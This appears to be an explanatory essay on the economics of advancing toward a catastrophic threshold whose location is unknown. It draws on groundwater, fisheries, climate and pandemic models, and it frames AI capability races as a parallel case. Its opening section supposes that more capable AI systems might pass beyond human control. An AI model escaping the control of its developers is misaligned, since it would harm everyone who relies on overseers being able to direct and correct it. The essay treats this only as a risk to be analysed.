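# Advancing toward a catastrophic threshold of unknown location: one decision maker, shared resources and AI races

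## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

The problem of an unknown catastrophic threshold arises when an activity brings greater benefits the further people push it, up to a point where much or all of the value disappears. Nobody knows where that point lies, and the surest way to find it is to cross it. Pumping groundwater, catching fish and burning fossil fuels all fit this description to some degree. Economists began studying the problem in the mid-1970s, first for mineral deposits and pollution and later for fisheries and the climate. In 2025 and 2026, game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others do, applied the same reasoning to competition between AI developers.

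### A reservoir that salt water can ruin

Diekert (2017) uses a simple example in *Threatening thresholds?*. Several users draw fresh water from a reservoir that rain or snowmelt refills every year. If they take too much, the water table falls so low that salt water enters and spoils the reservoir for good. The users know roughly how much water there is, but the geology is too complex for anyone to tell how much must stay in the ground. Salt water has not entered so far, so the amount they take now is safe. They must decide whether to take more and, if so, how much more.

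Real aquifers face this danger. *Intensively exploited Mediterranean aquifers* reviews the history of salt intrusion in the Nile Delta, on the Israeli coast and at Akrotiri in Cyprus. One of the critical limits in its analysis is the point at which seawater reaches the main pumping sites.

Yearly use is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the whole reservoir. The *threshold* is the level of use beyond which salt enters. It is fixed by the rock, and only its location is unknown. A *safe level* is one that the users have already tried without disaster, and the *frontier* is the highest level anyone has tried. Any step to an untried level is an *experiment*, even if a farmer takes it only to get more water.

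In the AI version, the level that rises is the capability of the most advanced system. More capable systems bring their developers more money and influence, but there may be a level beyond which a catastrophe follows, for instance because people can no longer control what they have built. The comparison with water use is loose in places. A water user can read a gauge, but developers share no single scale of capability. They may also take a larger step than they intended, because a new system may turn out far more capable than they expected.

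How much a user should risk depends partly on how much they value later years relative to this one. Economists express this by *discounting*, which means multiplying a benefit by a factor β, between 0 and 1, once for every year of waiting. A steady benefit of 1 a year, starting now and lasting forever, is worth 1/(1 − β) today, which is 20 if β = 0.95 but only 5 if β = 0.8. A user with the lower β has much less to lose if the reservoir fails, and so has more reason to gamble.

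It also matters who bears the loss. A *planner*, a single decision maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, weighs the extra water against the whole value of the reservoir. One user out of ten keeps all the extra water but bears only a tenth of the loss. Economists call an effect on others an *externality* when the person causing it has no reason to count it. Diekert points out that a second externality has the opposite effect, because an experiment that ends well reveals a new safe level to all ten users, but the one who took the risk gains nothing from the other nine's benefit.

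When several parties decide separately, theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. If nine users are about to empty the reservoir, the tenth saves nothing by holding back, so a general rush to empty it is an equilibrium even when all ten would be better off conserving the water.

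### How survival changes beliefs

Suppose that, before anyone drew any water, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the users have since reached 40 without harm. The threshold must lie between 40 and 100, a range of 60. Moving to 50 causes disaster if the threshold lies in the first 10 units of that range, which has a probability of 10/60, or about 17%. Before anyone drew any water, the chance that the threshold lay between 40 and 50 was only 10%.

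The general rule needs one function. Let F(s) be the probability, on the original beliefs, that the threshold lies at or below level s. If s has proved safe, a further step of length d crosses the threshold with probability

(F(s + d) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

The numerator is the initial probability that the threshold lies within the step, and the denominator is the initial probability of reaching the current level without disaster. In the example, this gives (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4). *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) describes a climate model that uses the same calculation, with temperature in place of water use and a ceiling beyond which disaster is certain.

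By surviving, the users learn only that the threshold is not in the range they have already tried. If a threshold near 60 and a threshold near 90 were equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely. The users get no sign of whether they are close to the threshold or far from it. Diekert compares the situation to blowing up a balloon. Experience with other balloons gives a fair idea of which sizes are safe, but it does not reveal when this one will burst. Waiting does not help in this model either, because the users have already learned whatever they could from similar reservoirs.

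Small steps do not reduce the danger either. Going from 40 to 45 succeeds with probability 55/60, and going on from 45 to 50 succeeds with probability 50/55. The product is 50/60, the same as for a single step from 40 to 50. Smaller steps would help if the system gave some sign before it failed, or if a small excess did less damage than a large one, but the plain case has neither feature. The plain case also assumes that the disaster shows itself at once. If salt takes years to reach the wells, a year without trouble is much weaker evidence of safety. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) includes such delays in its model.

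### Hazard per step and hazard per year

The *hazard* is the chance of disaster per small further step, given that none has happened yet. It equals f(s)/(1 − F(s)), where f is the probability density of the threshold (the probability per unit of the scale). In the example, the hazard is 1/60 per unit at level 40 and 1/20 at level 80. It rises because the threshold must lie below 100 and fewer possible locations remain as the level increases, not because the rock becomes more fragile.

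Hazard per unit of level differs from hazard per year, and confusing the two causes much trouble. *How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar, 2005) gives the conversion for resource extraction, which is to multiply the hazard per unit by the number of units added each year. At a level of 40, where the hazard per unit is 1/60, users who raise their yearly use by 2 units a year face a hazard of about 2/60 a year, or 3.3%. If they stop raising it, their hazard per year drops to zero at once, but the hazard per unit remains 1/60 for any further increase.

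Some models give every step of the same length the same chance of disaster, however far the parties have already gone. These models are equivalent to ones with a hidden threshold whose location follows an *exponential distribution*, a curve that starts high and falls by the same proportion over every equal distance. If the constant hazard is γ per unit, the probability of getting through a small step of length d is about 1 − γd. As the steps shrink, the probability of reaching level s unharmed becomes e^(−γs), which is exactly the probability that an exponentially distributed threshold lies beyond s. Conversely, with an exponential threshold, the chance of surviving a step from s to s + d is e^(−γ(s + d)) divided by e^(−γs), which equals e^(−γd). This does not depend on s, so the distance already covered does not affect the risk of the next step.

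The two sets of beliefs below have the same average threshold, 50, but imply very different risks for a step of 10 units.

| Level already tried safely | Risk if the threshold is equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100 | Risk if the threshold is exponential with mean 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 40 | 17% | 18% |
| 80 | 50% | 18% |
| 90 | 100% | 18% |

Kumar considers a constant hazard clearly unrealistic for a stock that must be finite, because the chance of running out ought to rise as the stock shrinks. The assumption is easier to defend for capability, since nobody can name a level at which catastrophe becomes certain. It is still a strong belief about something nobody has observed, and a modeler who adopts it for convenience also assumes that a long record of safe advances should not change the estimated risk of the next one.

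### Danger from moving and danger from staying

In the reservoir case, users who stop at 40 are safe there forever. Liski and Salanié call this the *unknown threshold approach* and contrast it with the *hazard-rate approach*, in which the chance of disaster in each period depends on the system's current level. Under the second approach, a high level stays dangerous as long as people remain at it, and they learn nothing from having survived so far.

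*Endangered aquifers* (Tsur and Zemel, 2002) traces the difference to the source of the uncertainty. If only the users' own pumping can trigger the event, and they just don't know some fact about the rock, a level that was safe last year is safe this year. If outside conditions also matter, such as polluted water spreading nearby, a level that did no harm last year may cause disaster next year if those conditions worsen.

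If staying put carries a constant hazard of h per year, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−ht), and Li and colleagues note that the expected time to disaster is 1/h. A hazard of 2% a year gives an expected 50 years before disaster, a 37% chance of lasting that long and a 14% chance of lasting a century. If disaster would leave nothing afterward, the hazard also adds to the discount rate, so someone who discounts the future at 3% a year and faces a 2% yearly hazard should weigh future benefits as if the discount rate were 5%.

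Diekert objects that in most models of this kind the disaster eventually happens with probability 1, even if everyone stops extracting or polluting. The objection holds if the hazard never falls below some positive floor, but not if the hazard can shrink quickly enough. For example, if the hazard starts at 2% a year and halves every ten years, the chance that disaster ever comes is only about 25%. Liski and Salanié criticize the unknown threshold approach for assuming that people are certain at every moment that they have not yet crossed, since few real systems reveal a crossing that promptly. Models of both kinds can look alike because their equations include a hazard, but the first kind treats the catastrophe as already on its way, while the unknown threshold kind treats it as avoided so far.

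Writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, make a similar distinction between *state risk*, which comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent there, and *transition risk*, or step risk, which comes from moving to a new condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of state risk, because a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them. An unknown threshold is a pure case of transition risk, and a hazard that persists at a constant level is a pure case of state risk.

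Advanced AI plausibly involves both transition risk and state risk. A new system might cross a threshold, and systems already in use might do harm in any year they stay in use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, observe that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which is wrong if any risky technology already exists. Halting development would then remove the transition risk of further steps but not the state risk from existing technology.

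Speed affects the two differently. Under an unknown threshold, doubling the pace doubles the hazard per year but halves the number of years, so moving from 40 to 50 carries the same 17% risk at any pace. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that doing dangerous experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged unless the hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, in which case going faster increases the total risk. This may be true of AI development, perhaps because hurried teams test less, but that is an empirical question the threshold model cannot resolve.

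### Kemp's cake and Cropper's catastrophes

Both approaches go back to 1976. Kemp and Long (2007), in *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size*, credit Murray Kemp with first asking, in that year, how fast to use up a deposit of unknown size. Economists call this the problem of eating a cake of unknown size. The size of the cake is the threshold, the amount eaten so far is the frontier, and every bite is an experiment that may end in what Kemp called "a moment of sorrow", when consumption drops to zero. If the size is known, the eater does best to take less and less over time. Kumar recounts that Kemp showed this need not hold when the size is unknown. Glenn Loury soon added that a constant rate is best exactly when the size follows an exponential distribution. This fits the property shown above, because the eater then faces the same prospects however much is gone and has no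 reason to change pace.

In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976), Maureen Cropper defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces a society's consumption to zero. She analyzed one kind from which society recovers, such as radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, and one that is final, such as accidentally exhausting a resource that has no substitute. The resource model is close to Kemp's cake and is an early version of the unknown threshold. The pollution model is an early version of the continuing hazard, because the event may strike whether the stock of pollution is rising, falling or constant, according to Tsur and Zemel's *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (1994).

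Neither the cake nor the mineral deposit offers a safe place to stop, because anyone who stops consuming it has nothing to live on. Tsur and Zemel introduced a safe option by studying groundwater that rain replenishes. Users can avoid all risk by taking only what flows in and holding the water at its lowest level so far, or they can take more and find out whether a lower level triggers the catastrophe.

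## How far one decision maker should go

### When a further step stops being worth the risk

Suppose that a planner can choose a level of the activity and keep to it forever. Let v(x) be the total value of doing so at level x, counting all future years, as long as the threshold lies beyond x. Crossing the threshold destroys all of this value at once. For a planner at the safe level s, the expected value of moving to x and stopping there is

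v(x) × (1 − F(x)) / (1 − F(s)).

The denominator is the same for every x, so the planner only has to maximize v(x)(1 − F(x)). At the maximum the slope of this product is zero, which means that v′(x)(1 − F(x)) = v(x)f(x), where v′(x) is the gain in value per unit of further advance. Dividing both sides by v(x)(1 − F(x)) gives

v′(x)/v(x) = h(x),

where h(x) = f(x)/(1 − F(x)) is the hazard per unit of level. The planner should stop when the proportional gain from a small further step equals the chance that the step brings disaster. A step that raises the value by 3% is worth a 2% chance of losing everything, but a step that raises it by 2% is not worth a 3% chance.

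Suppose, for example, that the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on it, so that h(x) = 1/(1 − x). If value is proportional to the level, v(x) = x, the rule becomes 1/x = 1/(1 − x), and the planner should aim for 1/2. If each extra unit adds less than the one before, as with v(x) = √x, the rule becomes 1/(2x) = 1/(1 − x), and the target falls to 1/3.

If both planners start at a safe level of 0.3, the one with v(x) = √x should move to 1/3, which carries a risk of (1/3 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 5%. If the step succeeds, the value rises by 5.4%, so the expected gain is only about 0.4%, and a planner who stayed at 0.3 out of doubt about the model would lose almost nothing. Going on to 0.5 would carry a risk of 29% and lower the expected value by about 8%. The planner with v(x) = x should take that 29% risk, even though the two planners differ only in how quickly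 extra units lose value.

The rule also depends heavily on what v includes. Starting from zero, a planner with v(x) = x accepts a 50% chance of total loss, because someone at zero has nothing to lose. If the disaster would also destroy something worth 0.4 that the planner already has, then v(x) = 0.4 + x and the target drops from 0.5 to 0.3. If the existing asset is worth 1 or more, the planner should never start. A planner who leaves out part of what a disaster would destroy will therefore set the target too high, even with a perfect estimate of the hazard.

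### Uncertainty can push the target either way

The *prior*, meaning what people believed about the threshold before trying any level, affects the answer through the hazard. If the threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.5, the hazard is 2 per unit everywhere. The average threshold is the same as before, but the exponential distribution gives more weight to low thresholds, so the planner with v(x) = √x stops at 1/4 instead of 1/3. If every unit of advance raises the value by the same proportion, a planner facing a constant hazard should never begin if the hazard is larger than the value's growth rate, and never stop if it is smaller.

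More uncertainty about the threshold's location does not always call for more caution. The table shows this for a planner who starts at zero, has v(x) = x and would lose everything by crossing the threshold. In every row, the average threshold is 0.5 and each location within the range is equally likely.

| Where the threshold may lie | Planner's target | Risk of crossing on the way |
|---|---|---|
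| Exactly 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.38 | 25% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 50% |

When the threshold's location is slightly uncertain, the planner retreats to the lowest level where it could be. When the range of possible locations is wide, avoiding all risk would mean giving up too much, so the planner accepts some risk. Diekert notes a similar split among earlier studies. Some found that uncertainty about a threshold supports a safe minimum standard, while others found that it can lead to less precaution. The effect on caution is clear only when beliefs become more pessimistic at every level. Diekert shows that if the chance of having crossed the threshold rises in this way, the parties in his model take smaller steps.

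### A loss that leaves something behind

Few disasters destroy everything. Let D(x) be the damage from a disaster at level x, measured as the value of staying at x forever minus the value of whatever remains afterward. A small further step brings a gain of v′(x) per unit and a hazard of h(x) of losing D(x), so the planner should stop when

v′(x) = h(x)D(x).

Liski and Salanié derive this condition for a planner who controls a stock, such as carbon dioxide in the air, when crossing the threshold causes disaster immediately. If the loss is total, D(x) equals v(x) and the condition is again v′/v = h.

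With a uniform prior and a planner who advances smoothly, a smaller loss raises the target. If the disaster takes away half of the value reached at that moment, the target rises from 1/3 to 1/2 for v(x) = √x and from 1/2 to 2/3 for v(x) = x. If it takes only a tenth, the planner with v(x) = √x should go as far as 5/6. A rational planner who has better ways of coping with a disaster will therefore accept a greater risk of causing one.

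### Why there is a range of resting points

Many activities have ordinary costs as well as a hidden threshold, so a planner would eventually stop even without a risk of catastrophe. Pollution, for example, does some harm at every level. A simple case is v(x) = x(1.6 − x), which rises until x reaches 0.8 and then falls. With a uniform prior and a total loss, the stopping rule gives a target of 0.4.

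A planner who starts at 0.2 should therefore climb to 0.4 and stop. Every level from 0.4 to 0.8 is a resting point, so a planner who inherits one should stay there. At 0.6, for example, going further is not worth the hazard, and going back would sacrifice benefits without making anything safer, since 0.6 has already proved harmless. A planner who inherits 0.9 should come down to 0.8, but only because of the ordinary costs.

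Tsur and Zemel obtained this result in their work of 1994 to 1996. *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel 1996) applies it to greenhouse gases. Within what they call the equilibrium interval, emissions should match the rate at which nature removes the gases, so that the stock stays constant. From outside the interval, the stock should move steadily to the nearer end. A planner who ignores the risk of a catastrophe would bring the stock to the same level from any starting point. An analyst can find the ends of the interval without working out the best path over time. In the notation used here, the lower end is where v′ = hD and the upper end is where v′ = 0. Liski and Salanié have since proved the result under weaker assumptions. Li and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a resource collapses when its stock falls too low, and the planner again keeps the stock constant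 if it starts between two levels.

Two planners with the same preferences and the same original beliefs can therefore settle permanently at different levels. In the example, a planner at 0.4 should refuse to move to 0.6, because the move carries a 33% risk of total loss. But if reckless predecessors have already moved to 0.6 and survived, their successor should stay there, even though the predecessors' gamble was a bad one given what they knew.

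The argument against retreat fails when each level has its own ongoing risk of disaster, or when a disaster may already be on its way. In either case, moving back can reduce the danger or the damage.

### The case for a single, immediate experiment

Diekert proves that when the loss is total and trying new levels is the only way to learn, a planner should experiment at most once, and do so immediately. A planner who stays at the current level for a year learns nothing, so next year's choice is the same as this year's. If a step would be worth taking then, it is worth taking now, because discounting makes earlier gains worth more. Splitting the step into smaller ones does not improve the odds either, as the reservoir example showed.

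Diekert shows that, in his model, moving straight to a new level is always better than moving there in stages if the last part of the move is worth making at all. He assumes that users get the water they draw in the year they cross the threshold and lose the reservoir from the next year on. Suppose that a planner with a discount factor of β = 0.95 starts at 40 on the reservoir's scale and values water in proportion to its amount. Staying at 40 forever is worth 800 units of water today. Moving straight to 50 is worth about 841.7, while going to 45 this year and to 50 next year is worth about 840.6. The slower route yields 5 fewer units in the first year. It also delays the disaster by a year if the threshold lies between 45 and 50, but this delay is worth only about 4 units on average.

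The result depends on the kind of learning, which Diekert calls "affirmative". He contrasts it with problems in which each trial gives a random sample, as when a gambler plays an unfamiliar slot machine. Repeating the trial is worthwhile in those problems because each one improves the estimate. He also cites similar older results, such as Dubins and Savage's 1965 analysis of when gamblers should take their chances in as few rounds as possible.

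The single experiment is a poor description of actual behavior. Diekert concedes that we don't observe many resources whose users raise the safe level once and then either ruin the resource or stay put. It is useful as a benchmark, because if a cautious planner should advance in stages, the situation must differ from the plain case in some way.

### What patience changes

Discounting does not affect the rule v′/v = h. A steady yearly benefit of u(x) is worth u(x)/(1 − β), and the factor 1/(1 − β) cancels when v′ is divided by v. An impatient planner cares less about both the later years that a disaster would destroy and those that a successful step would improve.

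Patience matters when the gain comes before the loss. In Diekert's model, the planner keeps the first year's extra water whatever happens, so the condition for staying put becomes u′(x)/u(x) = βh(x). For square-root benefits and a uniform prior, his exact solution on a scale from 0 to 1 gives 1/(1 + 2β) as the lowest level at which the planner should stay put. From a lower level s, the best step is (1 − (1 + 2β)s)/(3β).

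| Discount factor β | Lowest level at which the planner stays put | Best step from 0.3 | Risk of that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 38% |

In the last row, the planner steps to 0.57, although a planner already at 0.5 would stay there. This is because a long jump may cross the threshold early on, and the rest of the jump then adds to the first year's benefit without increasing the loss. The discount factor β covers the time between the gain and the loss. If that time is a few days, even an impatient planner has a β close to 1 and should act almost as the basic rule prescribes.

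The best step also shrinks as the safe level rises, which Diekert proves for a general class of benefits and priors. A planner with a valuable safe level has less to gain and more to lose from advancing further, and so wants to learn less about where the threshold lies.

### When a gradual approach is best

Limits on speed are the simplest reason for going in stages. If the planner with β = 0.8 from the table starts at zero and is free to jump, it should go straight to 0.42. If it can move at most 0.1 a year, the best plan is three full steps and then a shorter one, ending at 0.39. The limit makes the plan more cautious overall because, as the planner nears the end, it has already reached a valuable level that it knows is safe.

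Another reason to take short steps is that the damage may grow with the distance past the threshold, and a planner who crosses it in a short step will not have gone far beyond. Rafael Rob analyzed such a case in a model of firms building capacity for a new product, first in *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market under Uncertainty* (1988) and then in the published article, *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (1991). The threshold in his model is the size of the market, which nobody knows in advance. Crossing it is not catastrophic, but any capacity beyond it is permanently wasted.

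Suppose that the size of the market is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, that a unit of capacity costs 5 and meets demand worth 1 a year forever, and that β = 0.9. Rob's conditions then imply that a planner should build 24% of the remaining range each year, reaching 0.24, 0.42, 0.56 and so on. Competing firms would build only 9% of it, because no firm gets paid for what later entrants learn from its experience. Both the planner and the firms keep building until they find the threshold, and the small steps only limit how much capacity is wasted when they do.

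Most environmental problems lie somewhere between Rob's market and a total loss. Diekert examines a reservoir that stops refilling after the disaster, so the planner must live on the water still in the ground. The further the planner had gone, the less water remains. A planner acting alone then approaches the stopping point in several steps. A more patient planner moves more gradually, and the first step covers a much smaller share of the total advance when β = 0.95 than when β = 0.75. Diekert finds that a gradual approach is best only if what remains after the disaster declines steeply enough with each further step.

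The climate model in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) includes both limited speed and growing damage. It adds a hidden temperature threshold to DICE, a widely used model that links the world economy to the climate. Crossing the threshold makes temperature more sensitive to carbon dioxide in one version, and reduces how much of the gas oceans and forests absorb in another. The planner believes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C of warming since 1900.

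Without a threshold, the best policy in the model lets warming peak at 3.3°C. The possibility of the strongest change in sensitivity lowers the peak to 2.8°C, and that of the strongest weakening of the carbon sinks lowers it to 3.0°C. In these two cases, the best carbon tax for 2015 rises from about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide to between $13.50 and $14. The published article, *Watch Your Step* (2014), reports that the effect on the tax grows over time. When Lemoine and Traeger lowered the upper limit on where the threshold could lie to 3°C, the peak fell to just above 2.5°C. When they raised the limit toward 9°C, the policy approached the one without a threshold. Raising the limit widens the range but also moves the average threshold from about 1.9°C to 4.9°C, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty.

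In the same model, resting points like Tsur and Zemel's depend on the planner being able to control temperature precisely. Lemoine and Traeger built a version in which temperature responds to carbon dioxide without delay. The best policy in that version holds the temperature for most of a century at the highest level that has proved safe, and lets it fall only when cutting emissions has become cheap enough to be worthwhile for reasons other than the threshold. In the full model, past emissions keep warming the planet for years, so temperature peaks only after the concentration of carbon dioxide has begun to fall. Holding the temperature at its peak would then mean increasing emissions again, which is usually not worthwhile, so the long plateau disappears.

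Repeated experiments can also make sense when people can undo the damage. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a manager who can restore the environment at some cost after crossing the threshold. A crossing then has some value, because it shows that the threshold lies below the level just tried. In the paper's calculations, the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold several times before the manager stops experimenting. Unlike in Diekert's model, a more patient manager, meaning one with a lower discount rate, experiments more, because the knowledge remains useful for years and a crossing can be reversed.

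### When the probabilities themselves are doubtful

So far, the planner has not known where the threshold lies but has fully trusted the prior. When people have little confidence in the probabilities themselves, economists call the situation *ambiguous*, or Knightian uncertainty. Many people dislike ambiguous gambles more than gambles with known odds, such as a coin toss. One way to represent this dislike is to apply an extra, flattening function to the value of each possible outcome before averaging.

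If the loss is total and the planner maximizes the chance of survival times v(x)^k, where k lies between 0 and 1, the stopping rule becomes k × v′/v = h. Setting k to 1/2 moves the target for v(x) = x from 1/2 to 1/3, just as if the value were √x. Aversion to ambiguity makes this planner more cautious, and an observer could not distinguish it from the value of extra units falling faster.

If crossing the threshold causes only a partial loss, aversion to ambiguity can make the planner more or less cautious. Lemoine and Traeger distinguish two effects of a further step: it changes the chance of crossing, and it changes how much worse life is after a crossing than before one. Aversion to ambiguity alters the weight of both. It usually makes the planner willing to pay more to reduce the chance of crossing when the hazard is small. When the hazard is large and costly to reduce, it can make the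 planner willing to pay less, because an ambiguity-averse planner is especially concerned about the bad outcome, and money spent on prevention is no longer available if the disaster happens anyway.

In their climate model, aversion to ambiguity raises the best carbon tax only slightly because the yearly hazard is small. With a threshold that makes temperature moderately more sensitive to carbon dioxide, even extreme aversion raised the tax by only 6% in 2015 and 12% in 2050, and changed peak warming by less than 0.2°C. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) likewise reports only a small increase in the tax. These figures measure the effect of a planner's dislike of relying on a doubtful prior. They do not measure how much the policy would change if that prior were badly wrong, because the planner in the model still uses a single uniform prior. Varying the prior's upper limit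 had a larger effect than aversion to ambiguity.

*The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* (Titton, 2026) finds a much larger cost using a different comparison, between a planner facing Knightian uncertainty about a climate threshold and one with complete information. The uncertainty added 12% to 50% to the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more ton of emissions. For thresholds below 2.5°C, the increase was $20 to $40 per ton. Discovering the threshold early reduced the uncertainty premium by only 9%, which suggests that a planner should not go further now in the hope that better information will arrive in time.

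## What survival reveals when the disaster comes late

In the cases so far, any crossing was immediately apparent, so the planner always knew that the present level was safe. Liski and Salanié give the Greenland ice sheet as a counterexample. Enough warming will greatly speed up its melting, but the ice responds so slowly that nobody can tell whether the temperature passed the critical point in the 1970s or has yet to reach it. Similarly, biologists speak of an "extinction debt" when habitat loss has doomed species that are still alive.

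In Liski and Salanié's model, nothing visible happens when the level passes the threshold, but the crossing triggers a disaster after a random delay. The disaster has the same chance of arriving in each later year until it does, and going back below the threshold does not cancel it. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice. After the first crack, a skater can still turn back, and a fall near the shore does less harm than one far out. Unlike a skater who hears the crack, the planner does not know when the threshold has been crossed.

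### The legacy of past steps

The *legacy* is the probability that past steps have already triggered a disaster that has not yet appeared. Suppose that a step had a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, and that a disaster, once triggered, arrives at a rate of 10% a year. Right after the step the legacy is 20%. After t quiet years, either the threshold still lies ahead, which had a probability of 0.8, or the disaster is still on its way, which had a probability of 0.2e^(−0.1t). The legacy is the second possibility's share of the total:

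0.2e^(−0.1t) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.1t)).

The legacy is about 8% after ten quiet years and 3% after twenty. The yearly hazard is the legacy multiplied by the arrival rate, so it falls from 2% to 0.8% and then to 0.3%. Stopping now therefore brings safety gradually, rather than at once as in the plain reservoir case.

When the disaster comes late, the pace of past steps also matters. Suppose the reservoir's users have reached 40, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the arrival rate is again 10% a year. If they added 1 unit a year for forty years, the legacy is 14%. If they added 10 units a year for four years, it is 35%. Both groups ran the same 40% risk of crossing, but the slower one has had much more time to see the consequences. Liski and Salanié make the same point about Greenland, where we would have less evidence that today's temperature is safe if we had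 reached it quickly rather than slowly.

A planner who keeps advancing keeps adding to the legacy. If each year's advance has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold and the arrival rate is 10%, the legacy settles at 20% and stays there, however many years pass without disaster. A long record without disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the planner has never paused.

Liski and Salanié's planner knows the disaster's arrival rate, but in practice that rate may be as uncertain as the threshold. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters after a step with a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. In the last column, the planner considers rates of 10% and 1% equally likely.

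| Quiet years since the step | Legacy if the arrival rate is 10% a year | Legacy if it is 1% a year | Legacy if either rate is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| 20 | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 13% | 7% |

At a rate of 1% a year, the average delay is a century, so twenty years without a disaster give little evidence about whether the threshold has been crossed. A planner who merely suspects such long delays should put the legacy at 11% after twenty years, more than three times the figure for a planner who is sure the rate is 10%.

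### When to stop if a disaster may be on its way

A further step now has two possible costs. If the threshold still lies ahead, the step may cross it. If a disaster is already coming, the step cannot trigger it again, but may make it worse. Let L be the legacy, a the arrival rate and r the yearly discount rate. As before, h is the hazard per unit of level and D the damage from a disaster. D′ is the extra damage for each unit by which the level is higher when the disaster strikes. Liski and Salanié show that a planner who has been advancing should stop when

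marginal gain = a/(a + r) × [(1 − L)·h·D + L·D′].

The marginal gain is the value per unit of a small further step if there were no disasters, including both the immediate benefit and the lasting effect of a higher level. The first term in the brackets is the expected damage from triggering a new disaster, and the second is the expected damage from worsening one already triggered. The factor a/(a + r) discounts the damage for the time it takes to arrive. With r = 5%, it is 2/3 if the arrival rate a is 10% and 1/6 if a is 1%. A long delay therefore encourages a planner who discounts the future to go further, even apart from its effect on learning.

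Both older approaches are special cases of this rule. Without a delay, the factor becomes 1 and the legacy disappears, which leaves the unknown threshold rule, marginal gain = hD. With a legacy of 1, the disaster is certain to come and only D′ matters. Liski and Salanié interpret the hazard-rate approach this way, but the match is not exact, because in many hazard-rate models a lower level also postpones the disaster. In Liski and Salanié's model the arrival rate is constant, so the planner can only reduce the damage.

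The same rule gives two benchmark levels. A planner who knew that nothing had been triggered would stop at the *experimentation target*, the level where the marginal gain equals a/(a + r) × hD. A planner who knew that a disaster was coming would aim for the *damage target*, the level where the marginal gain equals a/(a + r) × D′. If the damage is the same at every level, D′ is zero and the damage target equals the level the planner would choose if disasters were impossible. If the damage rises steeply with the level, the damage target is low.

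### Fatalism or retreat

Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers the case in which the damage target is above the experimentation target, so that retreating does little to reduce the damage. It also requires that the highest level so far is below the experimentation target, and that the damage target is below both the no-disaster target and the highest possible threshold. The planner then never retreats. The level rises and settles between the experimentation and damage targets, and a larger legacy at the time of stopping leads to a higher final level.

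To see why in a simple case, suppose that each unit of advance is worth 1, that a disaster causes a loss of 1 whatever the level, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With a = 10% and r = 5%, the stopping rule becomes 1 = (2/3)(1 − L)/(1 − x). A planner with no legacy stops at a level x of 0.33, one with a legacy of 20% stops at 0.47, and one with a legacy of 40% stops at 0.60. When the disaster is more likely to be already coming, the planner has less to lose by going on and more reason to take the benefits while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

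In their carbon budget model, the fatalism can become extreme. The threshold is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before triggering a catastrophe. If a unit of emissions is worth more than the discounted damage it would add to a coming catastrophe, a larger initial legacy leads to a larger budget. Above a critical legacy, the planner never stops emitting, which makes the catastrophe certain. In the general model, the legacy changes along the way, so the theorem relates the final level only to the legacy at the time of stopping.

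The second theorem covers the opposite case, where the damage target is below the experimentation target. It applies to best plans that stay below both the no-disaster target and the level at which a crossing would be certain. With a large enough legacy, the planner first retreats to limit the damage from a disaster that may be close. As years pass without a disaster, the legacy shrinks and the planner advances again. If the highest level ever reached was below the experimentation target, the level eventually approaches that target. If it was above, the level returns to the old maximum and never exceeds it. The legacy determines how far and how long the planner retreats, but not where the level ends up.

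A pandemic illustrates both theorems. The level is the number of infected people, and beyond an unknown threshold the health system breaks down. In one set of calculations, the planner puts a high value on production relative to lives. The experimentation target is 50 infections, the damage target is 110, and the planner would accept 300 if there were no danger of a breakdown. Starting from 32, the planner lets infections rise and stops between 50 and 110, at a higher number if they had been rising fast beforehand. In the other set, mortality weighs more and infections start at 230, which would be the right number if a breakdown were impossible. Any legacy then justifies a complete lockdown at first, because a small reduction in infections from that starting point sacrifices almost nothing. The lockdown lasts longer as the legacy rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, but infections always return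 to 230 if no breakdown occurs.

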